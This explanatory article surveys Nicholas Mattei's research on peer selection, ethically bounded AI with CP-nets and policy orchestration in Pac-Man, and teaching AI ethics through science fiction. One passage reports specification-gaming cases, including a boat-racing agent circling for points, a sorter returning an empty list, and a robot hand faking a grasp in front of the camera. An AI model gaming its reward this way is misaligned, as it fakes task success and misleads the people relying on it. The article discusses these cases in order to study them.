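4. If the clusters' shares are not whole numbers, use a lottery to round them up or down.
5. Fill each cluster's places with its highest scorers.

In the paper's example, eight people in four clusters choose five winners, and each person scores two others. The figures below are rounded:

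| Cluster | Points for each member | Cluster total | Share of the five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.98, B 0.97 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| 2 | C 1.45, D 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| 3 | E 0.55, F 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.02 |
| 4 | G 0.84, H 1.64 | 2.47 | 1.55 |

Each cluster gets one place, and the lottery determines which cluster gets the fifth. Cluster 4 has a 55% chance, clusters 1 and 2 have about 22% each, and cluster 3 has about 2%. If cluster 4 wins, the five winners are A, C, F, G and H.

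A reviewer gains nothing by scoring dishonestly. All her points go to other clusters and always add up to 1, so she cannot change her own cluster's share, and only people outside her cluster decide who ranks highest within it.

The lottery matters because a fixed rounding rule would bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose twelve people in three clusters choose four winners, the clusters' shares are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.1, and the extra place goes to the cluster with the largest fraction, here the second. A member of the first cluster could change her scores to move 0.2 of a place from the second cluster to the third. The shares would then be 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, and her own cluster would get the extra place. With the lottery, her cluster has a 40% chance of getting it whatever scores she gives. Aziz and colleagues proved that no fixed rounding rule can both fill exactly the right number of places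 and remove this incentive.

The method can choose a lower scorer over a higher one. In the example, G can win a place with 0.84 points while B misses out with 0.97. To estimate how much this affects the results, the researchers adapted code from PrefLib and simulated a competition like the 2014 one, with 130 proposals and 30 grants. On average, their method picked about one fewer of the top 30 proposals than taking the highest scores from honest reviewers. It usually did slightly better than an older method that gives every cluster a fixed number of places, and its advantage was largest when the good proposals were unevenly spread.

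These simulated reviewers shared the same underlying view of which proposals were best and differed only by random error. Real reviewers may disagree about what makes a proposal good, so the drawback could be larger or smaller in practice. Reviewers can also still favour a friend in another cluster, though organisers can put suspected colluders in the same one.

Mattei also worked on matching deceased donors' organs to patients. PrefLib's kidney files cover a different problem, in which patients with incompatible living donors swap donors. A computer can search a whole pool of patient-donor pairs for the best set of swaps, but organs from deceased donors arrive one at a time and must go quickly to someone on the waiting list, before anyone knows which organs will come next.

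## AI ethics at IBM and Tulane: limits on machine decisions and teaching through fiction

At IBM, Mattei began to study when a machine should not act on somebody's preferences, a question his voting research had not addressed. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), Rossi and Mattei argued that a capable system needs some freedom in how it reaches a goal, since its designers cannot foresee every situation, but that this freedom also lets it use means that people find unacceptable. They proposed ethically bounded AI, which pursues a goal only within ethical limits.

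They took their examples from a list that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had compiled. An agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles, hitting the same targets to raise its score instead of racing. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object.

Errors like the empty list are mistakes in stating a goal rather than moral failures, and a better-written goal would fix most of them. But designers also leave out moral expectations, which Rossi and Mattei called "underspecified yet expected values". A limit takes priority over a preference when, for example, a driver who wants to get home quickly has to keep to the speed limit, or a diner on a doctor's diet passes over a favourite dish.

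### Measuring the distance from an ethical priority

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed one way to set such limits in 2018. Their method uses two CP-nets, the compact graphs of conditional preferences from Mattei's dissertation, one for a person's preferences and one for the ethical priorities. Both rank the same options, so a computer can measure how far apart the two rankings are.

Here is an invented example, in which a driver chooses a route and a speed:

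| Choice | Driver's preferences | Ethical priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Route | School street (shorter) over main road | Main road over school street |
| Speed | 50 km/h over 30 km/h | 30 km/h past the school, 50 km/h on the main road |

The four options form six pairs. The two CP-nets order four of these pairs in opposite ways and one the same way, with 50 above 30 on the main road. The driver's CP-net does not rank the sixth pair, the school street at 30 and the main road at 50.

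The method Rossi and Mattei describe has two thresholds. If the distance between the CP-nets is below the first, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise it works down the person's ranking until it finds an option close enough to the ethical priorities, with the second threshold defining "close enough". If the designer tolerates at most two opposite pairs, the driver's CP-net is too far from the ethical one. Her favourite option, the school street at 50, comes last in the ethical ranking. One of her next-best options, the main road at 50, comes first in that ranking, so the system can stop there, which lets her drive at 50 but not take her shortcut.

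Counting pairs soon becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce about 550 billion pairs, so Loreggia and colleagues used an approximation that a computer can calculate quickly.

Because the first threshold measures overall agreement, a driver who shares the ethical priorities on nineteen choices out of twenty could pass even if the twentieth is whether to speed past the school. A strict threshold reduces this risk but means overriding more people on matters where they do no harm.

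CP-nets also cannot express every kind of rule, as Rossi and Mattei acknowledged, and someone has to write the ethical CP-net. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), which Mattei co-wrote, starts from data on people's moral judgements and uses CP-nets to model them.

### Learning limits from examples

The second method needs no written priorities. Mattei, Rossi and two IBM colleagues first tried it on film recommendations. A parent gives examples of films a child may or may not watch. The system learns the limits from these examples while also learning what the child enjoys. A setting determines how much weight the limits carry.

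Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, extended the idea to tasks in which each decision affects the next. Mattei and Rossi were among the nine authors. Their system learns two policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation:

- The reward policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most.
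- The constrained policy comes from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the demonstrations to the rewards that would explain them, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on those rewards.

A third component, the orchestrator, picks one of the two policies at each step.

The researchers tested the system on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Two capsules each make the ghosts "scared" and edible for a short time, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. They set an ethical limit against eating ghosts, which the system had to learn from examples.

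No person supplied the examples. The researchers trained a separate player with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 of its games, the system inferred these rewards, which are rescaled here to match the overall size of the game's own:

| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred reward (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +3 |
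| Clearing the maze | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | −930 |
| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −225 |

Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 and ate only three ghosts across all 100 games. Its average was close to 1,370, the most a player could score without eating ghosts. The maze has 97 dots, worth 970 points, and clearing it earns 500, but each step subtracts a point and the game takes at least 100 steps. Eating every possible ghost would add 800 points.

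The orchestrator learns from experience which policy to use. After each move it receives this reward:

λ × (*r*<sub>C</sub> + γ*V*<sub>C</sub>) + (1 − λ) × (*r*<sub>R</sub> + γ*V*<sub>R</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>C</sub> is the inferred reward for the move, and *r*<sub>R</sub> is the game's own reward. *V*<sub>C</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> are the expected future rewards from the new position under each policy, and γ discounts them because they come later. The user sets λ between 0, which always selects the reward policy, and 1, which always selects the constrained one.

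As λ rose, the player switched abruptly from eating many ghosts at 0.215 or below to eating almost none above 0.22. A rough calculation of the immediate rewards suggests why. Eating a ghost adds 200 × (1 − λ) and subtracts about 930 × λ, and the two balance when λ is about 0.18. Future rewards could explain why the actual switch came at a higher value.

At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back. The researchers chose this design over merging the two sets of rewards because anyone watching could see which policy was in control, though they noted that the policies themselves might still be hard to interpret.

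The experiment is better evidence that the parts work together than that a machine can learn ethics from people. The researchers allowed only the four events in the table to carry a reward, and eating ghosts was one of them. The only fact about the game they gave the orchestrator was the one it needed, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. They listed two problems as future work: learning without hand-picked features and coping with demonstrators who behave differently.

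### Who sets the limits

The team presented the work at IJCAI in 2019 under a bolder title, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses the experiment and treats "ethical policy" as a tempting but not obvious label for the constrained policy.

A CP-net of ethical priorities is only as good as the principles in it. Likewise, the constrained policy reproduces whatever the demonstrators did, so if they had eaten ghosts, it would have eaten them too. The policy also comes from maximising an inferred reward, so an error in that reward could lead to the same kind of loophole as in the boat race.

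Rossi and Mattei raised much of this objection themselves, under the heading "Who Decides the Ethical Boundary?" They noted that ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time, and asked whether human values suit machines, which lack guilt and empathy. They proposed that AI researchers work out the limits with social scientists, policy makers, consumer groups and the communities that the systems affect, and that scientific associations bring them together. This is sensible, but it does not settle what to do when those groups disagree.

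They also left open how to combine systems. Several devices that each stay within their own limits might still do harm together, so Rossi and Mattei wanted methods for working out the ethical properties of the whole from those of its parts.

### From science fiction reviews to a textbook

Mattei's other contribution to AI ethics is in teaching, and it began as a way to get students to read research. *Science Fiction as an Introduction to AI Research* (Goldsmith and Mattei, 2011) described an assignment in Goldsmith's AI course at Kentucky, for which Mattei was an occasional lecturer and sounding board. Instead of taking an exam, students could review a book, film or game with significant AI content. They had to judge whether its technology was feasible and read at least two technical papers or advanced book chapters to support their judgment.

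One student began with the walking forklift in *Aliens* and studied how a person with a few controls can steer a machine with many moving parts. Another examined the iris scanners in *Minority Report* and concluded that the cameras of the day, not the software, limited the technology. Some papers failed, including an early one that argued that the robot brains in Isaac Asimov's stories were feasible because a robot in *Star Wars* had one.

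Students rated the course on a scale from 1 to 4. Average ratings for whether it had stimulated them to read further were between 2.6 and 3.0 in the four semesters before the assignment and between 3.6 and 4.0 in the three after it (p < 0.0011). Ratings of the course's overall value also rose (p < 0.05). These ratings measure interest in AI rather than ethical reasoning. The comparison also covers seven semesters spread over nine years, and one of the later classes had only eight students. The projects replaced exams, which may have pleased students regardless of the science fiction.

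Discussing a technology's social effects was optional in that assignment. Goldsmith began using science fiction to teach a computer ethics course in 2013, according to AIhub's *Computing and technology ethics* (2023), an interview with the textbook's authors. She and Mattei worked with Emanuelle Burton, whose doctorate is in religion and literature. The three argued for the approach in *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* (2015) and wrote about teaching with an E. M. Forster story in *Using "The Machine Stops" for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

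With Walsh and two other AI researchers, they then wrote a guide for lecturers who wanted to add ethics to an AI course. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) introduces three ethical theories, each through its central question. For deontology, the ethics of moral law, the question is "what is my duty?" For utilitarianism, it is what would bring the greatest good to the greatest number, and for virtue ethics, it is "who should I be?"

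They recommended teaching all three because most American students arrive as utilitarians without knowing it. Utilitarianism also resembles the calculations that computer scientists already make. Students tend to apply it too narrowly, for example by counting the benefits of factory robots to owners and customers but forgetting the workers. The theory also does not define "good", so two people can accept it and still disagree about what matters.

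In 2018 Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei published a fuller account of their course, with sample materials. In 2023 MIT Press published their book *Computing and Technology Ethics: Engaging through Science Fiction*, written with Cory Siler and Sara-Jo Swiatek. The book has chapters on ethical theories, knowledge and data, personhood and privacy, technology and society, and professional ethics, followed by twelve stories.

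### Why stories

Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, who wrote the textbook, don't think a list of correct answers would help students for long, because nobody can foresee the problems they will meet at work. Many ethics courses use case studies instead. *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever writes a case has already picked out the ethical problem, and that noticing the problem is one of the hardest parts. In a story, as in life, the problem comes up while people are busy with something else.

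Stories also have characters whose personalities affect what they notice and choose, and an unfamiliar setting can make it easier to discuss a subject on which students already have firm opinions. Burton and colleagues answer the suggestion that teachers take examples from life by citing the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that philosophers actually replace literature with "bad literature".

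One story they use is Ken Liu's "Here-and-Now". Its main character, Aaron, earns money through an app on which people anonymously offer bounties for information. He enjoys guessing why they want it, but doesn't ask himself whether he should supply it. Then he sees a request about a car and recognises the number plate as his father's. His mother, who suspects an affair, posted the request using the app Aaron had taught her to use.

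Students receive one of the three theories and use it to describe the story. They identify the central problem, what people could gain or lose, which character could do something about it, and what else that character might have done. A student using deontology might write about what Aaron owes his parents, while one using utilitarianism has to count the harm to people who never used the app. Under virtue ethics, the problem may start long before the number plate, with the habits Aaron forms by filling requests. The teacher's guide suggests spending 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron before discussing the app in general, and includes details to bring up when a class settles on a simple answer.

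Tulane used the story in an elective on the history and effects of computing, with 150 students from nearly every major. They read it in the second week, then worked in small groups to analyse the app in the story and a technology of their own choice. Students rated the course materials and worksheets 4.6 out of 5, and 35 of the 98 who completed evaluations named the readings and worksheets as a strength.

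Results at the five other institutions in the report were more mixed. About 75% of students at the University of Illinois Chicago reported more empathy or compassion, but a few complained that the course was "too much like an English class". Many students at Kentucky read the stories and skipped the rest of the book. At Simmons University, students wanted a system that would tell them right from wrong, and the competing benefits and harms frustrated them. An instructor at the University of Michigan-Flint asked for warnings about graphic scenes because they could distress students who had lived through something similar.

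This evidence consists only of ratings, comments and instructors' impressions. None of the six courses had a comparison group, and Burton and colleagues report no test of whether students reason better about ethics afterwards. They cite research by Diane Horton and colleagues, who found that short ethics modules in ordinary computing courses can improve ethical reasoning. Their findings support teaching ethics to programmers but do not show that fiction works better than case studies.

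### Research at Tulane

In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave Mattei a five-year, $600,000 CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. IBM, Google and the US Department of Education have also funded his work, according to Tulane University. The Center for Community Engaged AI, which he co-directs, supported his part in the 2026 teaching report.

Much of his Tulane research is on fairness in recommender systems, such as those that suggest films to viewers or loans to lenders. A system that considers only what each user is likely to choose may keep showing the same popular items and neglect the people offering less popular ones. Since 2020 Mattei and his co-authors have applied methods from social choice, his original field, to this problem in a series of papers, including *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024). Social choice suits the problem because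 a system may have to reconcile several ideas of fairness in one list, much as a voting rule reconciles voters' preferences.

Standard definitions of fairness do not always carry over to recommendations. *Envy-Free but Still Unfair* (2025) looks at a test from research on dividing goods. A division passes if nobody would envy another person's share once one item was removed from it. Suppose two people each receive one recommendation, one a wonderful film and the other a dreadful one. This division passes because removing the wonderful film leaves nothing to envy.

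Mattei has continued to work with Rossi and Venable. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) began a line of research that borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) presents SOFAI, a design that combines the two. The Pac-Man system also combines different ways of making a decision, but those differ in whether they pursue points or obey a limit rather than in how much deliberation they involve.

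*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models Through Moral Foundations Theory*, which he and his co-authors wrote in October 2025, examines the values already present in language models. The theory, which comes from psychology, explains moral judgements by several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, that liberals and conservatives tend to weigh differently. A language model learns from text by a great many people, so it may have moral leanings that nobody chose, whereas the researchers in the Pac-Man experiment chose which value to teach through the demonstrations.
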